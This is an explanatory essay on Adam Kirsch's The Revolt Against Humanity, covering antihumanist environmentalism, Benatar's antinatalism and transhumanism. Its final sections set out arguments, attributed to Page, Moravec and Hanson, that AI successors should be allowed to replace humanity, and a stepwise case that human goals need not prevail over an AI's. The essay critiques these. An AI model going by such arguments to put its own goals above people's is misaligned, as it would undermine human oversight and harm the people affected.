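# Adam Kirsch's The Revolt Against Humanity

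## The book and its argument

*The Revolt Against Humanity: Imagining a Future Without Us* is a short book by the American poet and critic Adam Kirsch, published by Columbia Global Reports in January 2023. It is about a scattered set of thinkers who believe that humanity's dominance of the Earth will soon end and that people should welcome this. They fall into two schools. Radical environmentalists have given up on saving civilization and think the planet would do better without it, or without people altogether. Transhumanists want technology to produce beings more capable than humans and are content for those beings to take over. Kirsch argues that the two schools belong to a single revolt, although they disagree about almost everything else.

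Publishers Weekly's *The Revolt Against Humanity* lists the book as a $16 paperback of 104 pages. Kirsch is an editor of the Wall Street Journal's weekend Review section and has published about a dozen books, as Charles Rubin notes in The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*. He comes to the subject as a literary critic who belongs to neither school. Nicholas Lemann, who directs the series that published the book, regards the series as a news organization. In a letter to readers, also titled *The Revolt Against Humanity*, he explained that the series took on the book because a big idea can be news as much as a big event can. Kirsch also condensed the argument into an essay for The Atlantic, *The People Cheering for Humanity’s End*.

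Kirsch got the idea for the book during the pandemic. He told Templeton Ideas, the magazine of the John Templeton Foundation, that he noticed how much of his work and life could take place virtually, and how sharply society was divided between people who could work that way and people who could not. A future in which people do not live in physical bodies began to seem possible to him, and even partly under way. So he looked for the most radical expressions of developments that many people were experiencing. The book therefore covers extreme positions and is not a survey of what environmentalists or technologists typically think.

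### The terms

Kirsch calls the first school "Anthropocene antihumanism." He distinguishes it from ordinary environmentalism, which aims to improve prospects for both people and other living things. Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* warned of the dangers of the pesticide DDT, never denied that humans had a right to use pesticides, but she wanted methods that would not also destroy the people using them. Antihumanists think it is too late for that and that humanity deserves what is coming. Some look forward to human extinction, while others expect people to survive without civilization. Kirsch's examples include the philosophers David Benatar and Patricia MacCormack and the writer Paul Kingsnorth.

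The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the present age, in which human activity is the main force shaping the Earth. Mark O'Connell, in The New York Review of Books, calls the term "geologically disputed but culturally embraced", and Kirsch uses it in the cultural sense. He borrows from the legal scholar Jedediah Purdy the idea that human influence now reaches every part of nature. From Bill McKibben's *The End of Nature* (1989) he takes the idea that this is a spiritual loss as well as a practical one. For secular people, nature had partly taken God's place as something vast and alien that could humble them, and it can't do that once humans have altered all of it. This argument depends on how far human influence reaches and hardly at all on whether geologists recognize the age as a formal epoch.

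Transhumanism is the view that technology should carry intelligent life beyond the limits of human bodies and minds. Some transhumanists hope to do this by altering people through genetic engineering or "uploading", which means copying the pattern of a brain into a computer. Others await an artificial intelligence far superior to human intelligence. Either route would lead to posthumans, beings descended from humans or made by them that are no longer *Homo sapiens*. Here Kirsch draws mainly on the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

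Both schools reject humanism, which Kirsch defines as the belief that "the individual human being is the source of all value" (quoted by the theologian Gilbert Meilaender in the Catholic magazine Commonweal). This is a much stronger claim than the everyday one that human welfare matters a great deal. If people are the source of value, then a universe without people contains none, and it makes no sense to ask, as Kirsch's subjects do, whether such a universe might be an improvement.

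The word "extinction" also needs some care, because the two schools do not have the same event in mind. Émile P. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, separates several meanings. Torres is a philosopher and a severe critic of transhumanism, but the distinctions are useful whatever one thinks of the criticism:

- *Terminal extinction* happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever.
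- *Final extinction* happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever and leaves no successors.
- *Normative extinction* happens if there are successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

If genetic engineers created a posthuman species over a generation or two and the last unmodified humans later died out, that would be terminal extinction without final extinction. The same would be true if an artificial intelligence killed everyone and carried on by itself, since it would be a successor of a sort. Most transhumanists would still count that as a catastrophe if the machine had no inner life, and the third category covers this case.

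Antihumanists who want people gone hope for final extinction. Transhumanists dread final extinction but can accept terminal extinction if the right successors are in place. Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that two people can agree that humanity must avoid extinction while one wants to preserve the species and the other wants to replace it. Kirsch's phrase, the end of "humanity's reign on Earth", is loose enough to cover all these outcomes, as well as the milder one in which people survive but are no longer in charge. David E. Cooper (2023) observes in *A World Beyond Us* that Kirsch largely passes over such differences, and suggests that this is because Kirsch cares more about the attitude than the scenario.

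Torres also distinguishes the process of going extinct, including any suffering and early death, from the state of being extinct. Kirsch's question is about the state. He grants that a machine takeover would be bad for the people alive at the time, but asks whether the world that followed might still be morally preferable.

### The argument

Kirsch opens his *Atlantic* essay with the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote in *The Order of Things* (1966) that "man" was a recent invention and would one day vanish like "a face drawn in the sand". Foucault meant the modern concept of man, which he thought had emerged in the eighteenth century from new ways of thinking about biology, society and language, and would eventually be replaced. He found this a relief, because it meant that human ideas and institutions were open to change. But any new concept would still need people to think of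 it. Kirsch writes that even the most radical thinkers of the twentieth century stopped short of the literal disappearance of the species, unlike the people in his book.

That contrast is a little too simple. In a passage from *Mind Children* (1988) that Torres quotes, the roboticist Hans Moravec already announced, cheerfully by his own account, that humanity had entered its final century. He also suggested ways to speed up the change. Kirsch's claim is stronger if it means that such views used to be rarer and easier to ignore.

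The idea that humans could go extinct is fairly recent. Religions had always expected the world to end, Kirsch told Templeton Ideas, but according to a divine plan or as one turn of a cosmic cycle. Nineteenth-century geology, and then Darwin, made it possible to think that humans might die out as the dinosaurs had, for no purpose. Torres gives a similar history, in which most educated Westerners accepted the "Great Chain of Being" until the early 1800s. This was a complete hierarchy of creatures from which no kind could disappear. After Georges Cuvier and others discredited it, the decline of Christian belief among the educated removed the remaining obstacle to accepting that humans could go extinct. For a long time, people who accepted that the species would end could still assume the end was too far off to matter, but the thinkers Kirsch discusses believe it is near.

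The environmental crisis also changed what the end of humanity would mean. People have known since the late 1940s that they could destroy themselves in a nuclear war, but such a war would come from hatred and violence, which everyone already considers vices. Ecological destruction comes from things most people consider good, such as comfort, prosperity and having children. Kirsch compares the biblical commandment against killing with the one to be fruitful and multiply, which were traditionally seen as compatible. If having more people deprives other species and later generations of what they need to live, obeying the second begins to look like breaking the first. Human flourishing is then no longer simply good, because it conflicts with the flourishing of everything else.

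Antihumanists blame technology and the rule of reason for the damage, while transhumanists put their hopes in both. They disagree more deeply about minds, and David Randall (2023), in *Trans Antihumanism*, identifies this as the sharpest disagreement in the book. Antihumanists hold that the universe can have meaning with no consciousness in it, while transhumanists hold that it would be meaningless without minds to experience and understand it, but see no reason why those minds should be human.

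These views attack different parts of the same defence of humanity. Someone who thinks the species must continue might argue that nothing matters unless there are minds for it to matter to, and that humans are the only such minds around. Benatar and others reject the first claim as another case of human self-importance. Transhumanists fully accept it, and so worry a great deal that humanity will die out before it has built a successor, but they deny that humans will always be the only such minds. Either denial is enough to defeat the defence. The schools therefore arrive, for different reasons, at worlds from which, in Kirsch's words, "we have disappeared, and rightfully so".

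The word "rightfully" needs more argument than this, however. Showing that humans are dispensable does not show that it would be good to dispense with them. Antihumanists must also argue that people do more harm than their existence can justify, and transhumanists that our successors would be better, for example because they would be less cruel or would understand more. A reader could accept either of these claims and reject the other. The two schools strictly share only the claim that humans are dispensable. Kirsch told Templeton Ideas that for both "there's nothing essential about the existence of Homo sapiens". On Commonweal's podcast he phrased the underlying question as whether the existence of the species is "an absolute value".

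### Sacrifice and prophecy

Kirsch thinks the revolt attracts people because it does some of what religion does. If humans just happened to evolve, their existence serves no purpose, and he thinks people find that almost impossible to live with. Believers can say that God made humanity and put it in charge of the world, but secular people have no such answer. In the Templeton Ideas interview, he called the revolt "a post-religious religion" because it gives people a purpose without God and within the limits of science.

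Kirsch explains the revolt against humanity as a form of sacrifice. People show how much they value something by what they are willing to give up for it, and Kirsch says that giving things up also creates value, a principle long familiar in religion. A secular person who values the Earth, life, or knowledge can apply the same principle to the whole species, and the largest thing humanity could offer is itself. Kirsch lists three forms the offering might take: the destruction of civilization, an end to childbearing, and the replacement of people by machines. He sees in all three "high ethical ambitions" that find no outlet in comfortable modern lives. He thinks they appeal to people who are committed to science and reason but still want "an absolute moral imperative".

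The sacrifice is starker than in older religion. Oliver Wiseman, in the Washington Free Beacon's *It's the End of the World as They Know It*, quotes Kirsch's observation that religious accounts of the end usually promise a transformation, whereas extinction "implies that our disappearance will change nothing" in the cosmos at large. This fits the antihumanists well but the transhumanists less well, since many of them hope to be transformed personally and to live for a very long time. Rubin, in The New Atlantis, calls the association of self-sacrifice with transhumanism "a stretch". Kirsch's argument probably applies better to transhumanists who expect machines to replace people and do not expect to join them.

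Kirsch declines to judge whether any of the predicted futures will happen. He argues that predictions can matter even when they are wrong, and his examples are Christianity and communism. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus tells his followers that some of them will live to see the Son of Man coming in his kingdom. They did not, at least in any straightforward sense, but Christianity still changed the world. Kirsch does not claim that the revolt against humanity has reached the scale of either movement, and says that it might never do so, but he puts it in the same category, as "a spiritual development of the first order".

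It is reasonable to study a belief without first settling whether it is true. But the examples of Christianity and communism are weaker support for the forecast that this one will be influential. They show that a failed prophecy can remake a society, but they are among the few prophetic movements that won enormous followings, and a great many others disappeared without changing much.

### The forecast and Kirsch's own position

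Kirsch's most concrete prediction is that antihumanists and transhumanists will find themselves "on the same side" in future political struggles, most likely over population. Birth rates are falling around the world, and many governments are trying, mostly without success, to raise them. An antihumanist would welcome the decline and might want to speed it up. Kirsch told Templeton Ideas that one could easily imagine both schools agreeing that 70 million people would be better than 7 billion, because 70 million could do everything humans need to do and would burden the planet far less.

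In a passage Randall quotes, Kirsch also describes a secular class that believes its superior rationality makes it a better steward of the world, and calls it the natural audience for a "biopolitics of limit and transformation". Biopolitics is Foucault's term for politics that aims to manage the life of a population, including its births, health and deaths. According to Cooper, Kirsch thinks transhumanists would welcome a smaller population because they would prefer a scientifically educated few working towards a high-tech future to a large number of people living comfortably.

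Kirsch offers this as a scenario and does not point to an existing alliance. There are some reasons to doubt it. Many of the thinkers on the technological side want trillions more minds in the universe, most of them digital. The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions), treats population decline as a problem to counteract. But his suggested remedy, in a passage Torres quotes, is artificial general intelligence that could replace human workers, including researchers, and a world with that technology would have less practical need of people. So the two schools might well agree about how many human bodies the Earth should hold. They seem less likely to agree on what should happen to the rest of the planet, or to the matter beyond it, which some transhumanists would like to turn into computers.

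Lemann presents Kirsch as an observer of these ideas rather than their champion, and O'Connell, in The New York Review of Books, finds the book more concerned to analyze them than to condemn them. But Kirsch described himself to Templeton Ideas as "a humanities person" who feels an instinctive revulsion at a future cut off from the human past, in which art and the rest of culture would lose their value. Before writing the book, he might have said that people should resist these developments to protect what they value in humanity. Working on it made him doubt that reply. In his reading of history, people keep pursuing a belief or a technology even when they know they do not want to end up where it leads.

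## Anthropocene antihumanism: the case for an Earth without people

The environmental half of Kirsch's book starts from the claim that no part of nature is free of human influence any more. He takes this claim from McKibben and from Purdy's *After Nature* (2015), and many ordinary environmentalists accept it. In The Atlantic, he extends it to evolution and writes that the fittest species are now the ones most useful to people. He told City Journal that cows and chickens outweigh all other life on Earth. That is wrong as stated, since plants outweigh all animals many times over, but livestock do far outweigh wild mammals and birds.

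Rubin thinks McKibben's phrase "the end of nature" is partly an overstatement. He points out in The New Atlantis that people who expect an ecological disaster usually believe nature is powerful enough to make humans regret interfering with it. But humans can alter nature without controlling it. Greenhouse gases have changed the weather everywhere without giving anyone the power to choose it. Someone can therefore mourn that humans have altered nature, as McKibben does, and still predict disaster because they don't control it.

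Neither McKibben nor Purdy concludes that people should disappear. Kirsch gets from them to antihumanism through his point that the damage comes from aims people think good, so people could not stop it simply by becoming less greedy or violent. He also argues that repairing the damage would take more of what caused it, because only advanced technology can provide food, shelter and warmth for more than seven billion people. Kirsch writes, in a passage O'Connell quotes in The New York Review of Books, that "we have to keep pushing further into the Anthropocene" and hope to come out into a green world. Cooper reports that Kirsch sees the same problem in the biologist E. O. Wilson and the writer Naomi Klein, who want to save nature from human domination but have to advocate enormous human interventions to do it.

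The alternative would be to go back to fewer people using fewer resources, but according to The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, this may be so contrary to human nature that it can never happen. If repair means more control and people will not retreat voluntarily, only the collapse of civilization or human extinction can restore nature's independence. This argument holds only for someone who values that independence above nearly everything else. A person who mainly wants clean rivers and plenty of birds can accept that humans will have to manage the planet indefinitely.

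### The end of civilization and the end of the species

Kingsnorth and Hine (2009), in *The Dark Mountain Manifesto*, expect industrial civilization to fall. They wrote the twenty-page manifesto in autumn 2008, during the financial crisis, and a network of writers and artists formed around it. It ends with eight principles, also available as Resilience's *Eight principles of uncivilisation* (2010). Kingsnorth and Hine reject the belief that technology or politics can solve the converging crises, which they trace to the stories modern societies tell about themselves. They write that humans are "not the point and purpose of the planet" and that art should try to step outside "the human bubble".

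Hine (2018), in *The Dark Mountain Project*, explains what people can still do if there are no solutions. He borrows a distinction from John Michael Greer, a regular contributor to the project's journal, between problems, which can be solved while leaving everything else much as it was, and predicaments, which have no solution but can be handled well or badly. Hine thinks that industrial society is in a predicament. He recommends preserving knowledge that might not survive the coming decades, mourning lost species and languages, and making art that helps people absorb what they know about climate change. One journalist predicted that the Dark Mountain movement would cause more deaths than the Unabomber had dreamed of. Hine replied that, to the best of his knowledge, it had caused none. It had produced thirteen books and inspired a number-one album in Norway.

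Hine places Dark Mountain between trying to sustain the present way of life and embracing human extinction. Kirsch goes further, telling City Journal that Kingsnorth wants humanity to disappear, with the important qualification "at least in the form that it exists now". The philosopher Ian James Kidd, in *The Revolt Against Humanity by Adam Kirsch*, asks whether antihumanists mean the destruction of humanity or only of certain forms of human life, and notes that some writers who think consumerist civilization is finished hope for a better one afterwards. Kirsch's definition is broad enough to include Dark Mountain, but the project's founders aren't arguing for an Earth without people.

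Patricia MacCormack is a professor of continental philosophy at Anglia Ruskin University, whose *Manifesto sets out radical solution to the ecological crisis facing the Earth* (2020) presented human extinction as her answer to that crisis. In a passage from *The Ahuman Manifesto* that the church blog Stand Firm quotes, she argues that people conduct even their disputes about the environment in human terms. She calls the natural world the "differend", the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard's word for disputes in which one side cannot express the wrong it has suffered. Environmental reform would leave humans as judges in their own case, so MacCormack wants people to stop reproducing and to care for those already alive until the end.

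In his hostile review, *The Ahuman Manifesto by Patricia MacCormack*, Stephen Alexander reports that MacCormack's preface presents the book as a work of joy and radical compassion for all life on Earth. This is hard to reconcile with a line O'Connell quotes, in which she is "deeply saddened" that no plague or war has ever annihilated humanity. People could all stop having children without violence, but plagues and wars cause enormous suffering. It is also unclear how MacCormack can know that human extinction would liberate the rest of nature if humans cannot speak for it.

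### Benatar's asymmetry argument

David Benatar, a South African philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the state of the planet. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) he defends antinatalism, the view that bringing people into existence is wrong, on the ground that existence harms the people who are born. His best-known argument compares a situation in which someone exists with one in which that person never exists:

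| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Pain** | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good even though nobody enjoys it |
| **Pleasure** | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad because nobody misses it |

In *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply to his critics, Benatar explains that the values in the right-hand column are relative. Absent pain is "good" in that it is better than present pain, and absent pleasure is "not bad" in that it is no worse than present pleasure. Never existing is therefore better than existing with respect to pain and no worse with respect to pleasure. It follows that coming into existence is always a harm, even if the life is wonderful except for a single pinprick. Benatar is asking only what is better for the person concerned. As Kaila Draper emphasizes in *Benatar and Beyond* (2023), he leaves open whether the world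 would be better with that person in it.

Most people will want to reject the claim that absent pleasure is no worse than present pleasure. Benatar defends it by saying that it best explains four judgments that people widely share:

- We have a duty not to create someone who would be miserable, but no duty to create someone who would be happy.
- It is strange to have a child for that child's own sake, but not strange to avoid having one because it would suffer.
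- We can regret creating a suffering child for the child's sake, but we can't regret, for the sake of a happy child who never existed, that we failed to create it.
- We are sad about people suffering in distant places, but we don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an empty island.

A standard objection is that something simpler explains these judgments. The philosopher Rivka Weinberg suggests that people have interests only if they exist at some time, and that we have obligations only to people who do or will exist. Suppose a couple could have a miserable child, Sad, or a happy child, Happy. Creating Sad would wrong a real person, whose interests would suffer, but failing to create Happy would wrong nobody, because Happy would never exist.

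Benatar replies that Weinberg looks only at what happens when the couple fail in a supposed duty. If they fulfil the duty not to create Sad, nobody benefits, whereas somebody does if they fulfil the supposed duty to create Happy. Looking only at the successes would therefore reverse the result, so Weinberg needs a reason to look only at the failures, which Benatar thinks his asymmetry supplies. One could say instead that avoiding harm matters more than giving benefits, at least when creating people, but he thinks this would also lead to antinatalism because every life contains so much harm.

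Draper accepts the asymmetry but denies that antinatalism follows. On Draper's account, pain is bad unconditionally, while pleasure has value only if the person who would feel it exists at some time. The standard for comparing the two outcomes therefore depends on which one comes about. If a very happy person exists, her pleasure has value, and by that standard her life is better than never existing. If she never exists, her pleasure has no value, and by that standard never existing is better. Draper sees no reason to prefer either standard and concludes that the outcomes cannot be ranked. Draper relies partly on the common-sense judgment that a person with a very good life would not have been better off never existing. Benatar denies that judgment, so he is unlikely to be persuaded. But Draper shows that someone can accept everything in the table and still have children with a clear conscience.

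The asymmetry also doesn't establish how great the harm is. Benatar argues separately that most lives are much worse than people think, because people remember pleasant experiences disproportionately, get used to misfortune, and compare themselves with others who have the same troubles. He adds that even someone who rejects this should worry that parents play "Russian Roulette" with a child's life.

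Benatar wants humanity to go extinct by not replacing people who die, rather than by killing anyone. He holds that people who already exist have a strong interest in continuing to live, so a life may be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. Crooked Timber's *Better Never to Have Been* (2008) lists the means he allows, including contraception and abortion but not murder or forced abortion.

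Kirsch includes Benatar because Benatar thinks human extinction would deprive the universe of nothing valuable. Benatar attributes worry about a future without humans to arrogance or "misplaced sentimentalism". He also mentions human destructiveness as a separate argument against having children, so Kirsch has some basis for telling City Journal that Benatar is concerned for other species too. But Benatar resembles MacCormack only in this concern. He writes in the same book that it would be better if other species died out as well, since more sentient life means more suffering. By that reasoning, the Earth MacCormack hopes for, where wild animals flourish in our absence, would still contain far too much pain.

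Cooper notes that Kirsch finds the celebratory tone of MacCormack and some others "outrageous" and prefers Benatar's sober logic. According to Kidd, Kirsch nevertheless thinks that human brutality is reason enough to keep such ideas open for discussion. He expects the moral case for extinction to fail in practice, "on account of the very selfishness it bemoans". Selfishness is probably only part of the explanation, since Benatar says the great joy children bring to parents, grandparents and siblings makes it hard for people to believe that having them could be wrong. Kirsch seems more sympathetic to Dark Mountain. He quotes with approval Kingsnorth's remark that "action is not always more effective than inaction", and favours small acts of withdrawal and moderation.

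### Object-oriented ontology

If people are the only beings with an inner life, their extinction would seem to leave the world empty. Kirsch finds an answer in object-oriented ontology, a philosophy that treats humans as objects among others and denies that they are fundamentally superior to the rest. Graham Harman writes that every nonhuman object can be called an "I", because it has an inwardness that nobody can fully grasp. He does not mean that a rock is conscious in the way a person is. Timothy Morton, quoted in the Washington Free Beacon, urges solidarity with "non-human people", including plants and rocks. The political theorist Jane Bennett, whose work is closely related, thinks that picturing matter as dead encourages people to conquer and consume it. She points out that even a human body consists partly of bacteria and other nonhuman things, so "the its outnumber the mes".

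Rubin explains that this helps the antihumanist case because, if everything has some kind of inwardness, only the human kind will disappear with humans, which makes their disappearance easier to accept. But O'Connell objects that these philosophers want to remove the conceptual barrier around humanity, not to end humanity. He thinks they are antihuman only in the sense that Buddhism is, which denies that there is an unchanging self.

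Kirsch could reply that in The Atlantic he defines antihumanism as starting from a philosophical idea, the rejection of humanity's role as "Earth's protagonist". Harman, Morton and Bennett do reject that role. But by that definition, the label covers many people who would be horrified by MacCormack's proposal, and their popularity isn't evidence that more people are welcoming extinction.

Kirsch's use of Richard Powers's Pulitzer-winning novel *The Overstory* (2018) has a similar weakness. Some of its characters are environmental activists who believe trees are superior to people, and Kirsch takes the novel's success as evidence that the reading public is embracing antihumanist ideas. O'Connell objects that a character's opinions are poor evidence of what readers believe. The novel's success supports only the much weaker claim that many people will read several hundred pages that include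 such ideas.

### Who is to blame

The philosopher Nolen Gertz objects in Commonweal that antihumanists confuse the destructiveness of particular humans with that of humanity. Large corporations and governments drive climate change, and many ordinary people have already changed how they travel and what they buy. Gertz prefers to call the present age the "Capitalocene", as Jason W. Moore and Donna Haraway do. He thinks blaming everyone is a public-relations victory for the firms and governments responsible, since they can treat their conduct as human nature and carry on.

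Gertz is a little unfair to say that Kirsch does not address this criticism. Gertz himself quotes Kirsch's explanation that, for the most committed antihumanists, the corruption "goes deeper than today's feckless governments and corporations" and has been there since the species appeared. Kidd reports that Kirsch considers proposals by Klein and Purdy to curb corporate power and reduce inequality, and thinks they may be right but are unlikely to succeed in time.

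The claim that humans have always been destroyers needs evidence from before capitalism, and some exists. Many large animals disappeared, for example, and researchers often attribute this at least partly to early hunters. This makes it hard to blame only corporations. But it doesn't show that people can't behave differently, and the law professor Frank Pasquale, also in Commonweal, argues that they can. He regards the failure to stop global warming as political and reversible. Green energy has become much more affordable, nature reserves work, and governments could expand them until a large share of today's species survived.

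Kirsch could answer that a nature reserve is another form of human control, because it lasts only as long as people choose to protect it. That answer is good only if the goal is nature's independence rather than the survival of animals. His doubt that reform will come in time is a more serious reply, and Pasquale gives no timetable that would settle it. Neither Gertz nor Pasquale answers Benatar, since people would still suffer and die in a just society running on solar power.

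This dispute also bears on Greta Thunberg. Kirsch contrasts her with the revolt, though Oliver Wiseman's review in the Washington Free Beacon treats her as part of it. In the passage Gertz quotes, Kirsch says her speeches are calls to action, which implies that people can take remedial steps. Her words to the US Congress, quoted in The New Republic, fit this reading. She warned of "unspoken human sufferings" that would keep getting worse "unless we start to act now", and someone who welcomed the end of humanity would have little reason to object to delay.

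### Grief for nature and its forerunners

Cooper suspects that antihumanists are more human-centred than they admit. He tells of the founder of a Daoist church in the United States who, when asked about the ecological crisis, replied that he did not see one. From a truly disinterested point of view, in which cockroaches and rocks matter as much as people and pandas, the Anthropocene is just the latest episode in the planet's history. Calling it the ruin of nature means preferring one state of the planet to another, and Cooper thinks this preference is a human one.

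The objection is strong against object-oriented ontology, which gives no obvious reason to prefer a forest to a car park. It also applies to McKibben, whose grief is largely about what people lose when nothing remains to humble them. It is weaker against someone who cares about animals, because a panda can suffer and a rock, as far as anyone knows, cannot. Such a person can deplore what humans do to pandas without putting human interests first. But an Earth without people would not necessarily be safe for pandas. Rubin points out that humans might one day be able to deflect a large asteroid, and without them nobody would be there to do it.

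Rubin also says that Kirsch seems unaware of an important forerunner, the deep ecology movement of the 1980s, which the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss founded. Its members held that all parts of nature are in principle equally valuable, and one of them, Bill Devall, speculated that Sasquatch might represent a more mature kind of human. Alexander also makes the connection, listing deep ecology among the things MacCormack affirms. Kingsnorth and Hine draw on an older source, opening their manifesto with "Rearmament", a poem by Robinson Jeffers, who died in 1962. The open call for extinction seems newer. The deep ecologists realized that nobody could apply equal value strictly in a world where animals eat one another, and they spent their time building coalitions and working out how people could live with less technology.

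## Transhumanism: the case for posthuman and AI successors

Unlike the deep ecologists, who wanted people to live with less technology, transhumanists want far more of it. They see the limits of human bodies and brains as the main obstacle to a much better future. Kirsch writes in The American Scholar that their movement took shape in the 1980s and had its own publications and organizations by the 1990s. Of the routes transhumanists propose, enhancement and uploading would bring existing people into the posthuman future if they worked, but a superior AI might leave everyone behind.

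### Enhanced bodies

In the Transhumanist Declaration of 1998, about 20 scientists and writers called for people to use technology to overcome ageing, "cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering, and our confinement to planet Earth". They acknowledged that new technologies carried serious risks. In his 2006 essay "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow ...", Bostrom asks the reader to picture life as a posthuman, 170 years old and stronger than ever, inventing new art forms and listening to music that is "to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak".

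Transhumanists expect genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to make this possible. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, hopes that tiny robots in the bloodstream will continuously repair cells. The longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey predicts a "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine extends life faster than people age. Anyone still alive then could live indefinitely.

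The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg argues that people have a right to change their bodies in these ways. Nobody should force a disabled person to have corrective surgery, because people are entitled to keep the bodies they want. Sandberg thinks the same principle entitles them to acquire the bodies they want, such as one with green skin, even if others find the result strange.

Kirsch expects most people to accept enhancement as long as it arrives as medicine. Many found "test tube babies" sinister in 1978, but about eight million people have now been born through IVF. He thinks gene editing will follow the same path, despite the worldwide condemnation of He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Sandberg's argument does not cover the twins, because they did not choose to be modified.

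Kirsch's main complaint is that transhumanists overpromise. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that he was taking 250 pills a day to survive until technologies for reversing ageing arrived "in the second decade of this century", but that decade ended without them. Freitas expected medical nanorobots perhaps during the 2020s, which Kirsch thinks unlikely, although the decade has three years left. Bostrom has joked that two decades is the ideal distance for a prediction of radical change, because it is near enough to attract attention but far enough away for the necessary breakthroughs to seem possible. A missed date doesn't show that a technology is impossible, but it matters a great deal to someone like Kurzweil, whose plan depends on living until the technology arrives.

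### Uploaded minds

Uploading a mind to a computer would avoid the need to keep a body alive. In The Atlantic, Kirsch explains that a scanner would have to record the state of every synapse in a brain. Engineers would then load this pattern, called the connectome, into a computer that could imitate the brain's activity. Kurzweil calls himself a "patternist", meaning he regards patterns of information as the fundamental reality. If a mind is such a pattern, it should make no difference whether neurons or transistors carry it. The neuroscientist Randal Koene adds that people could make backups of themselves.

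If the scanner copied the brain without damaging it, there would be two people with the same memories, one in a body and one in a computer, and the one in the body would still grow old and die. A patternist could say that both are the same person, or that survival does not require there to be only one of you. Neither answer would be much comfort to the person still in the body. Uploading might therefore create a new mind without saving anyone from death.

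Some transhumanists want to go much further and turn most of the matter within reach into "computronium", a half-joking term for any material that can process information. To show the scale of this, Kirsch cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) for the claim that a computer using all the accessible matter and energy in the universe could perform at least 10^85 operations a second.

Kirsch mistakenly compares Bostrom's total of 10^85 operations with the speed of Fugaku, the fastest supercomputer of 2020, which managed about 10^17 operations a second. Bostrom estimates that a civilization that had spread to every star it could reach might perform about 10^67 operations a second, and that a typical star shines for about 10^18 seconds. Multiplying these numbers gives the total. Bostrom's cosmic computer would therefore be 10^50 times as fast as Fugaku, not 10^68 times.

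The correction doesn't affect Kirsch's point, which is that the mathematics makes the project seem rational but "hardly conceals the essentially religious nature of the idea". Kurzweil calls the transformation of matter into intelligence "the ultimate destiny of the universe", and Kirsch compares this with the Hindu belief that the individual soul is identical with the world-spirit. Scholars of religion had noticed the resemblance earlier. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot 2026) cites a 2008 article in which Robert Geraci described the future that Kurzweil and Moravec imagine as a "fantastic paradise". The resemblance helps explain why people find these ideas moving, but it's not much of an argument against them, because people's reasons for wanting a brain scanner don't affect whether anyone can build one.

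### Why should human goals prevail?

An AI that could learn about any subject could also learn to design AI. It might improve itself, use its greater ability to improve itself again, and end up more capable than all of humanity combined. Transhumanists call this the singularity. Bostrom thinks it reasonable to worry that the decisive change could take only an hour or two and be over before the AI's makers realized what had happened.

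Kurzweil wrote that electronic circuits were already more than a million times faster than the electrochemical switching in brains. In a passage that The New York Review of Books quotes, Kirsch concludes that an AI exactly as intelligent as Albert Einstein should be able to think 2,739 years' worth of Einstein's thoughts in one day. The arithmetic is right, since a million days is a little over 2,739 years of 365 days. But fast switches do not guarantee fast thought, because billions of neurons work at the same time and the machine would have to match that as well. It would also need evidence. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and however fast he thought, he would still have had to wait for the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers tested the theory's prediction about the bending of starlight.

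Speed is in any case a poor reason for humans to make way. The best argument for AI successors is about what makes minds valuable:

1. Human life is valuable because of what human minds can do and experience, such as understanding, love and joy. Belonging to a particular species adds nothing.
2. Other kinds of mind could have these capacities too, perhaps to a greater degree.
3. Those minds could also be free of the cruelty and hatred that have disfigured human history.
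4. If their goals conflicted with ours, we would therefore have no impartial reason to insist that ours prevail.

Ord accepts something like the first step when he says he loves humanity for its "capacity to flourish" and not for being *Homo sapiens*. This step is hard to reject. If kind and intelligent aliens landed tomorrow, few people would think their happiness didn't matter because of their biology. Kirsch adds that humans, like God after giving people free will, might no longer have the right to intervene when their creations make mistakes.

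However, the second and third steps are only about what AI could be like. An actual AI might be cleverer than people but crueller, or it might feel nothing. The conclusion also leaves out the claims of people who already exist. A surgeon may not take someone's organs to save a wiser and kinder patient, even if the world would be better for it. So the argument works better for a succession over many generations, with nobody dying early, than for a takeover.

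Bostrom and Ord study human extinction in order to prevent it. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks is a catalogue of disasters, from "bangs" that kill everyone to "whimpers" in which humanity survives but achieves very little of what it could have. Ord puts the chance that humanity will destroy itself in the next hundred years at about one in six. He also thinks that reaching our full potential would probably involve "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". In terms of the earlier distinction, both dread final extinction, while Ord hopes for a transformation.

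### Advocates of AI successors

Others have been more willing to accept the end of humanity. Wright (2026) reports in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* that Moravec was announcing "the end" in 1987 and looked forward to machines "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants". The best-known later defence comes second-hand from the physicist Max Tegmark, who recalled in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had argued at a 2015 birthday party for Elon Musk that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. In Tegmark's account, Page expected things to go well if people let digital minds be free, and accused Musk of being "speciesist" for worrying about them.

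The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar case in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He argues that future AIs will be "literally our descendants", not alien invaders. He defines a person's genes as whatever in that person shapes how their descendants behave. For the last ten thousand years, he says, most human genes in this sense have been cultural. People are giving AIs human tendencies such as humour, friendship and a liking for music, and AIs will pass these on to the AIs they build, so he argues that they will carry our genes into the future. Natural selection favours creatures that care for their descendants, even very different ones, so he thinks fighting AIs would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

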